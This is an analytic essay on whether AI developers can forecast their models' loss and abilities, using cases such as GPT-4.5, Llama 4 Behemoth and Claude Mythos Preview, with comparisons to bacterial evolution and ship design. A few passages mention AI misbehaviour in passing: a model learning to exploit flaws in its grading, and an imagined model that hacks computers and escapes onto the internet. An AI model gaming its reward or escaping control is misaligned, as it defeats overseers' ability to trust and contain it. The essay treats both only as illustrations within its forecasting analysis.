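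The team was confident that it could predict loss. One speaker named two defining features of the GPT approach: developers can predict the loss on held-out text, and a lower loss makes the model more intelligent in "intangible, amazing, mysterious ways". Another said the model had nuanced abilities that nobody had anticipated, giving common sense and a grasp of nuance and context as examples. These examples are hard to check because the team had no earlier test for them.

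Some parts of the training recipe scaled differently from what the team had expected, and some changes made during the run helped more than expected. When the team voted on the likely cause of a set of faults, the true cause, a bug in a simple summation in the PyTorch software library, got the fewest votes. Mark Chen told Kantrowitz that OpenAI often stops its large runs, analyses them and restarts them. When engineers use a forecast to spot faults, as Marin's team did, their repairs also bring the run back towards the forecast, so a final loss close to the prediction partly results from months of corrections.

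Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou (2025), in *Meta Superintelligence*, a report from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, write that OpenAI saw promising signs of generalisation in its GPT-4.5 experiments, then realised mid-run that staff had copied parts of the company's codebase, which served as the held-out text, from public sources. The model had memorised that code from its training data. Larger models usually memorise more, so such an overlap could make the loss fall faster with size than the ability to predict new code improves. A forecaster could then predict the loss accurately and still overestimate how well the model predicts new code.

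OpenAI's release page lets readers compare GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o and with o3-mini, a smaller model that OpenAI had trained to reason at length.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science questions) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |
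| SimpleQA (factual questions) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15% |

GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4o on every test, which fits Chen's statement to Kantrowitz that OpenAI was still "seeing the same returns" from scale. But o3-mini did better on the mathematics, science and software-fixing tests that attracted the most attention. OpenAI had no reasoning models on the market when it began planning GPT-4.5, and it could have forecast GPT-4.5's scores correctly without foreseeing that a smaller model would beat them.

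*OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* (Kahn, 2025) gives a less flattering account from two former employees, who said that OpenAI had originally intended the model to be GPT-5 and changed its plans when the model didn't improve enough across the board. Chen, quoted earlier, said the name simply followed the trend. In the April discussion, a team member explained that each whole version number stands for a hundredfold increase, so a tenfold increase adds half a number. Both accounts may be true, because a company can hope for a larger improvement than it projects. Neither is conclusive, since Chen had a product to sell and the former employees were anonymous. But OpenAI's later loss chart supports Chen on one point, since GPT-4.5's loss was well below GPT-4o's.

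GPT-4.5 was weakest on usefulness for its price. OpenAI charged 15 to 30 times as much for it as for GPT-4o and said at launch that it might stop offering the model to software developers. OpenAI's testers preferred GPT-4.5's answers in 57% to 63% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no preference. A loss forecast doesn't indicate how people will react to a model, and reactions to GPT-4.5 varied. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it "a nothing burger", while the team recalled that people liked it "much more than we thought".

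### Llama 4 Behemoth

Meta announced its Llama 4 series on 5 April 2025, while the largest model, Behemoth, was still training. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) describes Behemoth as one of the world's smartest language models and reports that it already outperformed GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics benchmarks. The report does not forecast Behemoth's final scores, but it shows what Meta wanted the public to expect.

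Six weeks later, Reuters' *Meta delays release of its 'Behemoth' AI model, WSJ reports* (2025) cited people familiar with the project as saying that engineers were struggling to improve the model significantly and staff doubted it was enough of an advance to justify a release. Meta had moved its internal target from April to June and then to the autumn or later. *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (Nusca, 2025) notes that the company had never publicly committed to a date. Slashdot's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab Considers Shift To Closed AI Model* cites a July *New York Times* report that Meta had finished training Behemoth but held it back because of poor internal performance. Work on new tests stopped after Meta set up a separate superintelligence laboratory.

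Predicting Behemoth's performance from Llama 3 would have required only a short extrapolation in compute. Behemoth used 288 billion parameters on each token, and Meta said its training mixture had more than 30 trillion tokens. If Behemoth was trained on 30 trillion tokens, it took about 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 1.4 times as much as the largest Llama 3 model. Even with twice as many tokens, the factor would be below three. For Llama 3, Meta had extrapolated the loss on ARC-Challenge answers across a 3,800-fold increase in compute and come close to the final score.

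The larger difference was in how Meta built the model. Llama 4 was Meta's first mixture-of-experts series, and the SemiAnalysis report attributes Behemoth's problems to several new choices. One was a change to attention, the operation that lets a model use earlier tokens. Attention requires computation that grows with the square of the text's length, so Meta divided the text into blocks, and in many layers a token could use only earlier tokens in its own block. A chain of reasoning often runs past the end of a block, so in those layers its later steps could not draw directly on the earlier ones. The analysts believe that Meta lacked the tests on long texts that would have revealed this weakness. Pretraining loss probably would not have revealed it either, since most tokens can be predicted from the text just before them.

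Meta also changed how Behemoth matched tokens to its experts, the groups of parameters that divide the model's work. At first, each expert selected the tokens it would process. This spreads the work evenly during training, when each expert can select from many thousands of tokens. But a finished model writes one token at a time, which leaves the experts almost nothing to select from. Partway through the run, Meta switched to the more usual method, in which the model selects experts for each token. According to the analysts, the result was meaningfully worse than a model trained that way from the start. Meta also switched mid-run from public web data to data collected by its own crawler, which the team had trouble cleaning.

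The analysts add that Meta put some features into the large model without first testing them separately in small ones. If they are right, the failure came before any extrapolation, because a scaling curve from small runs applies only to the recipe used in those runs, and Behemoth's recipe changed twice during training. Meta had developed a method for carrying settings such as learning rates from small models to large ones, and reported that it worked well. Such a method can find a good learning rate for a flawed design without fixing the flaws.

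This account is the analysts' reconstruction, and Meta has not published a loss curve to check it against. Behemoth's loss may even have matched an internal forecast. Meta did get some use from Behemoth by training the smaller Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, partly on its predictions. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta's next major model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 and was competitive with the leading models on many tasks.

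### Claude Mythos Preview's skill at finding software flaws

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview (2026) did better than people expected. In its system card, Anthropic describes a "striking leap" in scores on many benchmarks over its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Because the model was so good at finding software security flaws, Anthropic at first gave access only to selected organisations, including Google, Microsoft and the security company CrowdStrike, so they could fix flaws before others found them.

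Anthropic had not trained the model on security tasks, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Its skill at breaking into software came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. Khatri and colleagues' curves for reinforcement learning do not cover this kind of transfer. Even with a perfect curve for each of its coding environments, a developer would have had to guess how much this skill would improve.

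But a developer can expect a skill to emerge as a by-product of training. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same understanding as fixing one, so any developer that trains a model heavily on code has reason to expect some improvement in hacking skills. Anthropic's "leap" is a comparison with an earlier model, so it doesn't show what the company had predicted. If the company expected hacking skills to improve, but by less than they did, its mistake was in estimating how much general ability would improve this particular skill.

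The public trend in test scores correctly pointed to much stronger models. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports scores on capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the player breaks into a computer system to find a hidden piece of text. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. The ratio of successes to failures rose more than eightfold, from about 0.37 to 3.2. Another rise of that size would have brought the score to about 96% by February 2026. But scores were nearing the test's maximum, and a score near 100% would not show whether a model could find unknown flaws in widely used software as well as solve exercises.

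### Warnings about biological and cyber risk

Developers' safety frameworks base their rules on how dangerous a model's abilities are. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5, it rated the model Low for cybersecurity and Medium for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Under its rules at the time, OpenAI could release a model only if the risk with safeguards in place was Medium or below, and could continue developing it only if that risk was High or below.

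These ratings describe a model that already exists, while a forecast gives developers time to build safeguards first. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) describes safeguards such as automated systems that detect harmful requests and people who quickly catch what those systems miss.

On 18 June 2025, OpenAI warned that it expected upcoming models to reach its High level in biology (Jackson, 2025, *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Create Bioweapons*). According to the definition quoted by BGR, a High model could give meaningful help to novices with basic relevant training, "enabling them to create biological or chemical threats". OpenAI's best reasoning model at the time, o3, was below that level. A month later, the company treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer, as High. It did the same with GPT-5's reasoning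 model in August and, much later, with GPT-5.5 and the biology model GPT-Rosalind-5.5, according to OpenAI.

The warning was borne out in that OpenAI soon applied the High safeguards. This is weaker evidence that OpenAI can forecast biological ability, because it applied them to ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 only as a precaution. Precaution is reasonable when missing a dangerous model would be much worse than adding unnecessary safeguards. If it would do a hundred times as much harm, effective safeguards are worth having whenever the probability that the model is dangerous is above 1%.

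Suppose a developer is about to release ten models and gives each a 20% chance of having the dangerous ability. It would sensibly treat all ten as High. The forecast "our next models will be treated as High" would then be right for all ten, even though only two, on average, would be able to help a novice build a weapon. The company also decides the classification itself, so it can make its own forecast come true. A measured result would not depend on that decision. Researchers could, for instance, give the model to some novices and not to others and compare how far each group gets on a harmless task that requires the same skills.

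The June warning also came only about a month before the first model it covered. By then OpenAI may already have been testing that model or a similar one. Such a warning gives outsiders useful notice, but it requires much less foresight than a prediction made before training. In May, Anthropic announced new precautions only when it released Claude 4, citing a potential risk that the model could help spread biological and nuclear threats.

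OpenAI's warning on cybersecurity was a better forecast. On 10 December 2025, the company told Axios that its upcoming models were likely to pose a High risk (*New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, 2025). It was already planning as though they would (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk*). Within nine months, OpenAI's evaluations of GPT-6 Astra confirmed that the model had reached Critical, the level above High.

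OpenAI correctly warned that a dangerous level of ability was coming, but Astra reached a higher level than the one OpenAI had named. Because of this difference, OpenAI had to pause some of its work to strengthen its security.

### How company leaders compare with other forecasters

Leaders of AI companies also make dated public forecasts, usually about the whole field. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of such forecasts from several groups. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders expected within six months tended to happen in six to 18 months.

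The table lists some forecasts that proved too low. An AI agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

| Forecaster | Target | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Todd | FrontierMath, difficult mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd | LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
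| Most forecasters | Time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Superforecasters | Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. More than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and Alpöge used Claude to prove another, the Riemann hypothesis, in November. Todd had estimated a 7% chance that AI would solve one by the end of 2027.

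Todd blames the misses partly on uncertainty about whether the faster progress of 2024 would last. In early 2025 nobody knew, so Todd often forecast a rate halfway between the old and the new. Todd also underrated small gains when benchmark scores were low. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%.

Company leaders have an advantage over everyone else in the comparison because they see unreleased models and know how much compute they have ordered. They also have a reason to exaggerate, since optimistic forecasts attract investors, but their errors were smaller than those of people without that incentive. Predicting that an ability will arrive in six months when it takes 18 may count as slight optimism about the field, but it would be a serious error in the schedule for a particular model, as Meta found with Behemoth.

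Many leaders' statements are too vague to compare with results. At the release of GPT-5.5, Pachocki told reporters to expect "extremely significant improvements in the medium term" and called recent progress "surprisingly slow", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*. The sharp improvement in OpenAI's later models suggests he was right about the direction. But he gave no measure or date, so he could have defended the prediction after almost any year of progress. A comparison limited to precise forecasts covers only the people willing to make them, who may also be better informed.

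### Which forecasts reach the public

Developers decide which of their forecasts to publish, usually after they know the results. This can make their forecasts look much more accurate than they are, even if every published figure is true. Suppose a company forecasts 20 benchmark scores, with errors that follow a bell curve and average 4 points in size. If it publishes only the five most accurate forecasts, the average published error will be about 0.9 points, and readers will think the company is more than four times as accurate as it is.

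A company can also choose which results it is judged by. Understanding AI reports that Llama 4 did well on benchmarks partly because Meta had tuned particular versions of the models for well-known tests, published those scores and then released different versions. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, later said that the "results were fudged a little bit". A forecast of Llama 4's scores could have matched the published figures but been wrong about the models Meta released.

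Selection is strongest when a company shelves a model. Asked about Behemoth, a Meta spokesperson said the company had not released everything it had developed in the past, according to BusinessGhana's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness*. Outsiders know about Behemoth's troubles only because Meta had announced the model early and employees talked to reporters. If a company quietly abandons a disappointing model, nobody outside can score the forecast that led it to start the run. OpenAI's plan to register predictions before training would have addressed this, provided it published all of them, including those for models it never released.

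Press coverage, by contrast, favors surprises over models that perform as their developers expected. A delayed flagship or a model too dangerous for general release makes news. Behemoth and Mythos Preview show that large surprises happen at leading companies, but a few famous cases are not enough to estimate how often.

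## Does this foresight resemble engineering or blind search?

People who compare AI training to engineering can point to developers' accurate loss forecasts.

1. A blind search, such as evolution, cannot foresee what it will produce.
2. AI developers foresee what their training runs will produce.
3. Therefore AI training is not a blind search.

A fair comparison requires asking the same question about evolution and AI training, but the premises are about different things. Evolution lacks foresight because the process itself contains no plan, and no population of animals carried a design for the eye before eyes existed. In AI, the foresight belongs to the developers, who watch the process from outside.

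The AI training process itself has no more foresight than evolution. The training program adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the latest text and holds no description of the finished model. Unlike evolution, in which changes arise at random and the helpful ones spread, the program calculates the direction of each change. Reinforcement learning is a little closer to evolution, because the model produces many attempts and the program reinforces the successful ones.

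In a comment on his 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky on the forum LessWrong, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote that natural selection resembles research and development in many ways but lacks "actors who think ahead". AI training does have such actors, since developers choose the recipe, the data and the budget, but this leaves open how much of the result they choose.

Evolution is a blind search, but onlookers might still be able to predict its results, and biologists have tested whether they can.

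### Predicting the fitness of bacteria

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve identical populations of the bacterium *E. coli*. Every day, researchers move a hundredth of each culture into fresh liquid, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold, over about 6.6 generations, until they run out of glucose. This is a blind search because mutations arise at random, and bacteria that grow faster leave more descendants without anyone selecting them.

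The laboratory freezes samples every 500 generations. Frozen bacteria can be revived, so researchers can put descendants and ancestors in the same flask and let them compete. Fitness is the ratio of their growth rates. In 2013 Michael Wiser and colleagues fitted two formulas to the average fitness w after t generations:

w = 1 + 0.7007t/(t + 4431)

w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.0950

The upper formula approaches a limit of about 1.70. The lower one is a power law with no limit, in which each doubling of t eventually adds about 7% to fitness. Both fit the data closely, with correlations of 0.969 and 0.981 according to slides from a 2017 talk by Lenski. But when Wiser and colleagues fitted them to only the first 20,000 generations, the power law accurately predicted fitness up to generation 50,000, while the formula with a limit consistently underestimated it.

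The laboratory then tested both formulas on 10,000 more generations, running more than 1,100 competitions with nine of the twelve populations (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015, *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*).

| Generations | Gain predicted by formula with a limit | Gain predicted by power law | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 to 50,000 | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
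| 50,000 to 60,000 | 0.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 40,000 to 60,000 | 1.3% | 3.9% | 5.1% |

The power law did much better, though the bacteria still gained about 30% more fitness than it predicted. That error was only about 1% of total fitness. Loss forecasts can also look accurate because most of the total loss hardly changes.

Loss forecasts reach much further than the forecast for the bacteria. The biologists extrapolated from 20,000 generations to 50,000, a factor of 2.5 in time, while OpenAI extrapolated GPT-4's loss over a factor of at least 10,000 in compute. But the biologists still predicted the overall result of a blind search, so accurate loss forecasts are not evidence that training is anything other than a blind search.

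Predicting the total also didn't require a full understanding of the process. According to *Microbial Experimental Evolution*, a biologist twenty years earlier might have expected fitness to peak after a few thousand generations, but it was still rising after 61,500. Researchers found the power law in the data, much as Kaplan and colleagues found theirs for loss. *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) adds that a slowing fitness curve alone does little to distinguish competing explanations.

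The smooth average also hides abrupt changes. Lenski's slides show that a single population improves in steps over short periods, as bacteria with a very helpful mutation take over the flask. The steps become a gradual curve when averaged over the populations and a long time, just as many separate skills could add up to a smooth loss curve.

### Citrate in one flask of twelve

The liquid in the flasks also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use as food when oxygen is present. Zachary Blount and colleagues reported in 2008 (abstract reprinted in Discover's *Historical contingency & evolution in E. coli*) that no population evolved this ability for more than 30,000 generations, although billions of mutations had occurred in each. By generation 31,500, one population could feed on citrate, and it became larger and more diverse. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon,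 D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) notes that after 30 years it was still the only one of the twelve populations that could.

The new ability came from a small change. *E. coli* already has a gene for a protein that brings citrate into the cell, but it normally uses that gene only when there is no oxygen. In the successful population, a copying error put a second copy of the gene next to a genetic switch that is on when oxygen is present.

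The power law for average fitness did not predict this. The standard fitness test does not work on bacteria that eat citrate, so Lenski and colleagues had to leave that population out when they tested the power law. The forecast's good record therefore excludes the experiment's most famous surprise. AI forecasters have a similar problem when they leave out the questions that small models never answer.

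Blount and colleagues used the frozen samples to rerun evolution from different points. They found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion ancestral cells, or among 9 trillion cells descended from bacteria of the first 15,000 generations (quoted in The Panda's Thumb, *Historical contingency in the evolution of E. coli*, 2008). Bacteria from later generations evolved the ability significantly more often. The team concluded that by generation 20,000 some mutation had made citrate use more likely to evolve, more than 10,000 generations before anyone observed it.

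Suppose a forecaster at generation 30,000 had used the record so far to estimate the chance that any of the twelve populations would evolve citrate use in the next 1,500 generations. The populations had gone 30,000 generations each, or 360,000 in total, without a success. If the true rate had been three successes per 360,000 generations, there would still have been a 5% chance of seeing none. At that rate, the chance of a success in the next 1,500 generations would have been about 14%. The record was therefore compatible with any chance from zero to about 14%, and even this calculation wrongly assumes a constant rate. A developer whose small models all score zero faces much the same uncertainty.

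Biologists disagree about how much such outcomes depend on luck. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) explains that selection could lead every population to the same few good solutions, or the outcome could depend on the order in which random mutations appear. *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (Minnich and Hovde, 2025) agrees that no other population in Lenski's experiment has gained the ability to eat citrate. But Minnich and Hovde's group had earlier obtained citrate-eating *E. coli* repeatedly, within about a hundred generations, by growing the bacteria with citrate as almost their only food.

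The ability was therefore rare as a by-product but common when the conditions selected for it directly. Similarly, AI developers have better reason to expect an ability they train for than one that might emerge from pretraining.

### What a ship designer knows before the ship exists

Engineers have long used small models to predict how large machines will perform. In the 1870s the British engineer William Froude built a tank at Torquay and towed model hulls through it to find out how much power a full-size ship would need.

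A hull's resistance comes mainly from the waves it makes and the friction of water along its surface. Froude found that a model makes the same pattern of waves as the ship, only smaller, if its speed divided by the square root of its length equals the ship's. The resistance from waves then grows with the cube of the length. Friction follows a different rule, so he measured it separately by towing long planks. To predict a ship's resistance, he subtracted the friction from the model's resistance, scaled up the remainder and added the friction he had calculated for the ship.

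For example, a ship 160 metres long might have a planned speed of 10 metres per second. A 1/25-scale model of it is 6.4 metres long and has to move at 2 metres per second. If the model's resistance is 60 newtons, of which 40 are friction (the forces in this example are invented), the other 20 are multiplied by 25³, or 15,625, to give about 310,000 newtons for the ship. Adding a calculated 320,000 newtons of friction on the ship brings the total to about 630,000. Multiplying all 60 newtons by 15,625 would have given about 940,000, almost 50% more.

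The Admiralty let Froude check his method by towing a real warship, HMS *Greyhound*, at sea, and the measured resistance agreed well with the forecast.

Loss forecasters also split a total into parts that scale differently, the reducible and the irreducible loss. But Froude's rule for waves follows from the laws of motion, so it also applies to untested hull shapes. The exponent in a scaling law comes from fitting a curve to small runs, and developers usually have to refit it when they change the training recipe. The closest equivalent to Froude's rule in AI is muP, the method for carrying learning rates from narrow networks to wide ones. It has a theoretical basis, but it predicts good settings, not the finished model's loss or abilities.

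The quantity being predicted also matters. A ship's resistance determines how much engine power it needs to reach the speed the customer ordered, but a language model's loss is only loosely related to what its customers want.

Engineers also meet problems they did not predict. When Charles Parsons tested his steam turbine ship *Turbinia* in 1894, it was far slower than he had planned. The propeller turned so fast that bubbles of vapour formed in the water behind its blades and reduced its thrust. Ordinary towing tanks reproduce this effect poorly because the air pressure on the water is not scaled down with the ship. Parsons built a special tank to study the bubbles, fitted several smaller propellers and reached about 34 knots in 1897. He had not predicted the problem, but once he understood it he could design a ship that avoided it.

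### Four kinds of foresight

The table compares AI training, Lenski's bacteria and ship design on four kinds of foresight: extrapolating a total, naming specific abilities in advance, building something to a specification, and explaining why the result works. For the bacteria, the foresight is the biologists'.

| Kind of foresight | AI training | Lenski's bacteria | Ship design |
|---|---|---|---|
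| Extrapolating a total | Good for the loss of a fixed recipe | Fairly good for average fitness | Good for resistance |
| Naming specific abilities | Sometimes, if smaller models already show some progress | Poor for citrate use | Usually good, with exceptions such as *Turbinia* |
| Building to a specification | Partial, mainly for tasks that a program can grade | None, because nobody sets a target | Good, and normally required |
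| Explaining why the result works | Limited | Partial, and mostly afterwards | Good for the main forces |

AI training resembles ship design in that a total can be extrapolated, but the same is true of evolution. This kind of foresight therefore can't settle whether AI training is more like engineering or blind search.

The cases differ more clearly in whether anyone predicted a specific ability. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance on groups of programming problems, while no biologist predicted citrate use. But the small models could already solve those problems some of the time, whereas the bacteria showed no measurable progress on citrate for 30,000 generations. When AI developers have had as little evidence, their record has been closer to the biologists'.

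Specifying a result requires some control over it. Developers have some control in reinforcement learning, where they choose the tasks and write the program that grades the answers. This is more like breeding animals than designing ships. A breeder can reliably produce faster horses without knowing how to design a horse, but the horses may also have weak legs. Similarly, training can raise a model's scores and also teach it to exploit flaws in the grading.

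AI training differs most from ship design in how well developers can explain the results, since by Pachocki's account they mostly harness a process less interpretable than their own techniques. Biologists can name the genetic change that made citrate use possible, though Leon and colleagues note that the full set of events that prepared for it remains unknown. AI developers can rarely explain as specifically how a large model acquired an ability.

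Training may not be a blind search, because developers plan much of the process and the training program calculates its steps. Accurate loss forecasts do not establish this, however. Developers engineer the training procedure, but nobody designs the resulting model in detail.

### The dispute over GPT-3

The difference between predicting a total and naming abilities was also central to the discussion on LessWrong in November 2021. Yudkowsky and Christiano had been debating whether AI would transform the world abruptly or gradually. Christiano expected AI to become useful in many areas by small steps, with earlier systems doing most of what later ones do. Yudkowsky thought a system could cross a critical threshold without a long series of slightly weaker predecessors.

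In the comments, Matthew Barnett, who wrote questions for the forecasting site Metaculus, posted a chart of progress on Penn Treebank, an old text-prediction benchmark. GPT-3 was ahead of the trend, but he estimated that ordinary progress would have reached its score one or two years later, so he did not find the jump very shocking.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied that GPT-3 was important because it could do things nobody had predicted, not because of its score on Penn Treebank. Gwern imagined questioning a forecaster who had drawn a straight line through the losses. The imaginary forecaster couldn't say at what loss a model could hack computers and escape onto the internet, which ability would appear next, or how much money a further small improvement would bring in, and could only extend the line to predict future losses.

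Gwern also doubted that the trendline was reliable, writing that "Trendlines are not caused by the laws of physics." The trend in Froude's wave resistance does follow from physical laws. In Gwern's view, AI progress consists of many S-shaped curves, each from a new method, and continues only if someone finds the next method in time.

Yudkowsky agreed, and said this was part of why he had trouble finding bets to make with Christiano. He cared about smooth loss curves only if they had a known relation to the questions Gwern asked. He wrote that people want to know when humans will land on the moon, not whether brain size has followed its trend for a million years. He added that someone who had watched AI develop on several other planets could have learned at what loss each ability appears and used the loss to predict new abilities.

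Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found relations between models' performance on common benchmarks and on harder tasks. A company behind the leaders can now use relations like these to predict abilities in its own models that another company's model has already shown. The company training the most capable model has no such example to learn from.

Christiano rejected the charge that gradualists could predict only meaningless numbers. He was willing to use smooth trends to forecast benchmark scores, the jobs AI would do and the money people would pay for it. He said Yudkowsky should propose other measures if he thought these were the wrong ones. Barnett likewise told Yudkowsky to "predict a discontinuity," define it precisely and offer a bet.

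Another reply defended the link between loss and abilities. According to this reply, researchers actively study how perplexity relates to scores on particular tasks, and sharp jumps should be much rarer than smooth relationships, though arithmetic might be an exception. For example, in a Google paper on chatbots, human ratings of how sensible and specific the answers were rose almost linearly as perplexity fell.

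Gwern then asked whether Barnett could name anyone who in 2018 had predicted what GPT-2 would do with 1.5 billion parameters, and what a tenfold increase would add. Barnett said no, but objected that this was a much more specific question than whether a model would reach GPT-3's measured score. Each was right about a different question, since Barnett was defending the forecast of an overall score and Gwern was asking for a list of abilities.

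Another commenter argued that a total can be worth predicting even without such a list. For decades, Moore's law was a good predictor of how many transistors would fit on a chip. Nobody could have used it to predict the transistor density at which the iPhone would appear, but people could correctly infer from it that more surprising products would come. Computer chips are among the most carefully engineered objects in the world, so developing a technology is not necessarily a blind search just because nobody can say what it will eventually do.

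### How both sides have done since

The benchmark forecasts published since 2021, including backtests such as ByteDance's, support Christiano's view for many ordinary tests. But regular trends are less common than he and Barnett suggested. Lourie, Hu and Cho found them in fewer than half of the tasks they examined.

Another commenter in the 2021 discussion did give numbers, with a median forecast of at least two cases in 2022 in which a hundredfold increase in model size led to a nonlinear gain in ability, and at least 100 by 2030. Wei, Tay and colleagues published dozens of apparent cases in 2022, some of them from older models. Whether the forecast was right depends on how many of those jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring, so even a numerical prediction can be hard to judge without an agreed measure.

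Yudkowsky and Christiano managed to agree on one test, the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest of six very difficult problems for school students. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records their probabilities that an AI would win a gold medal at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025, which were 8% for Christiano and 16% for Yudkowsky. Christiano separately gave a 4% probability that an AI would solve the hardest problem.

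In July 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. According to a comment under Christiano's post, a prediction market on the question resolved to yes and Christiano confirmed the result. Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability that Christiano had, so someone who had trusted both equally should now trust Yudkowsky up to twice as much as Christiano on such questions. Had no AI won gold, the same calculation would have favoured Christiano by only about 1.1 to 1 (0.92/0.84). Christiano cautioned that neither of them had thought carefully about the contest, so even the factor of two may be too large.

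The result does show that Christiano was too confident about mathematics. In the 2021 discussion, he had also guessed that within five years automated solvers could do about 10% of the problems considered for the contest, excluding geometry and one kind of inequality. Yudkowsky thought the gold medal was more likely than Christiano did, but even he gave it less than one chance in five.

The medal is weaker evidence about sudden jumps. Christiano had written beforehand that the bet would provide little evidence about extrapolating trends, because automated theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems happened to be no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, while the remaining problem was much harder than any they had solved. With a harder set of problems, the same models might have missed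 gold. A medal has a cutoff score, so models can suddenly start winning one even when their ability improves gradually.

The old dispute resumed in November 2026, when OpenAI published its losses. In a reply that Mowshowitz reprints, Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would fall where on the scale. Gwern had made the same objection five years earlier. Pachocki set his thresholds without naming any specific ability in advance, so they don't resolve the objection.

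However, many abilities may not appear at a fixed loss. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, 2026) compared publicly available reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity. Their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index still rose over time, at 52% of the rate of the best such models (uncertainty range 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' closed models. If it does, about half of the progress comes from changes that the loss does not measure, and even a perfect table of losses and abilities would soon be out of date. A useful forecast would have to specify the post-training and the amount of reasoning as well as the loss.

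Loss curves alone do not identify new abilities, as Gwern and Yudkowsky have rightly said. Christiano and Barnett have also been right that this does not make abilities unpredictable, because forecasters can often extrapolate scores on tests of those abilities. Neither side had a method for predicting an ability that no existing model showed.

### What follows for abrupt or gradual progress

The examples do not support the inference that AI progress will be gradual if training is like engineering and abrupt if it is like evolution. Evolution is a blind search, yet average fitness in Lenski's flasks rose gradually and fairly predictably, although the ability to use citrate appeared late and in only one population.

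Engineers can also predict an abrupt change. Yudkowsky has compared advanced AI to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each neutron leads on average to k new ones. When k is below 1, one neutron leads to a total of 1/(1 − k), counting itself. That makes 10 neutrons at k = 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. Above 1, the reaction keeps growing until something stops it. Enrico Fermi's team, which built the first reactor in Chicago in 1942, measured the neutrons as the pile of uranium and graphite grew, and predicted closely when it would cross this threshold. They could do so because they had a theory of what would happen at k = 1. AI developers have no comparable theory for predicting whether a threshold exists or where it is.

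Developers can also fail to foresee an ability that improves gradually. If nobody has written a test for it, it may improve through several generations of models before anyone notices, and the late discovery can then look like a sudden jump.

A change also looks more abrupt when the models being compared are further apart in size. Edouard Harris, another commenter in the 2021 discussion, pointed out that companies increase the size of their models in large steps, so a single step can cover much of an S-shaped curve. Suppose a score on such a curve rises from 10% to 90% over a hundredfold increase in compute. If each new model uses twice the compute of the last, the largest rise between two models is from about 42% to 58%. If each uses 14 times as much, roughly the gap between the two largest GPT-3 models, the score can go from 22% to 78% in one step. Training models of intermediate size would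 show that the rise is gradual.

Christiano's case for gradual progress rests on competition, not on developers' foresight. He argued that when many well-funded companies work on the same technology, they have already made the easy improvements, so the leading systems rarely leap ahead. He expected that before any AI could set off explosive progress within a day, an earlier one would be able to do it within a month.

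Events in 2026 are mixed evidence for Christiano's argument. Cotra and Denain measured a sudden fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss, which his argument implies is unlikely at a leading company. If OpenAI was catching up on delayed improvements, as gw argues, then a leading company in a crowded field had left large gains unused. But the capability indices, which are closer to what Christiano offered to bet on, showed no matching jump.
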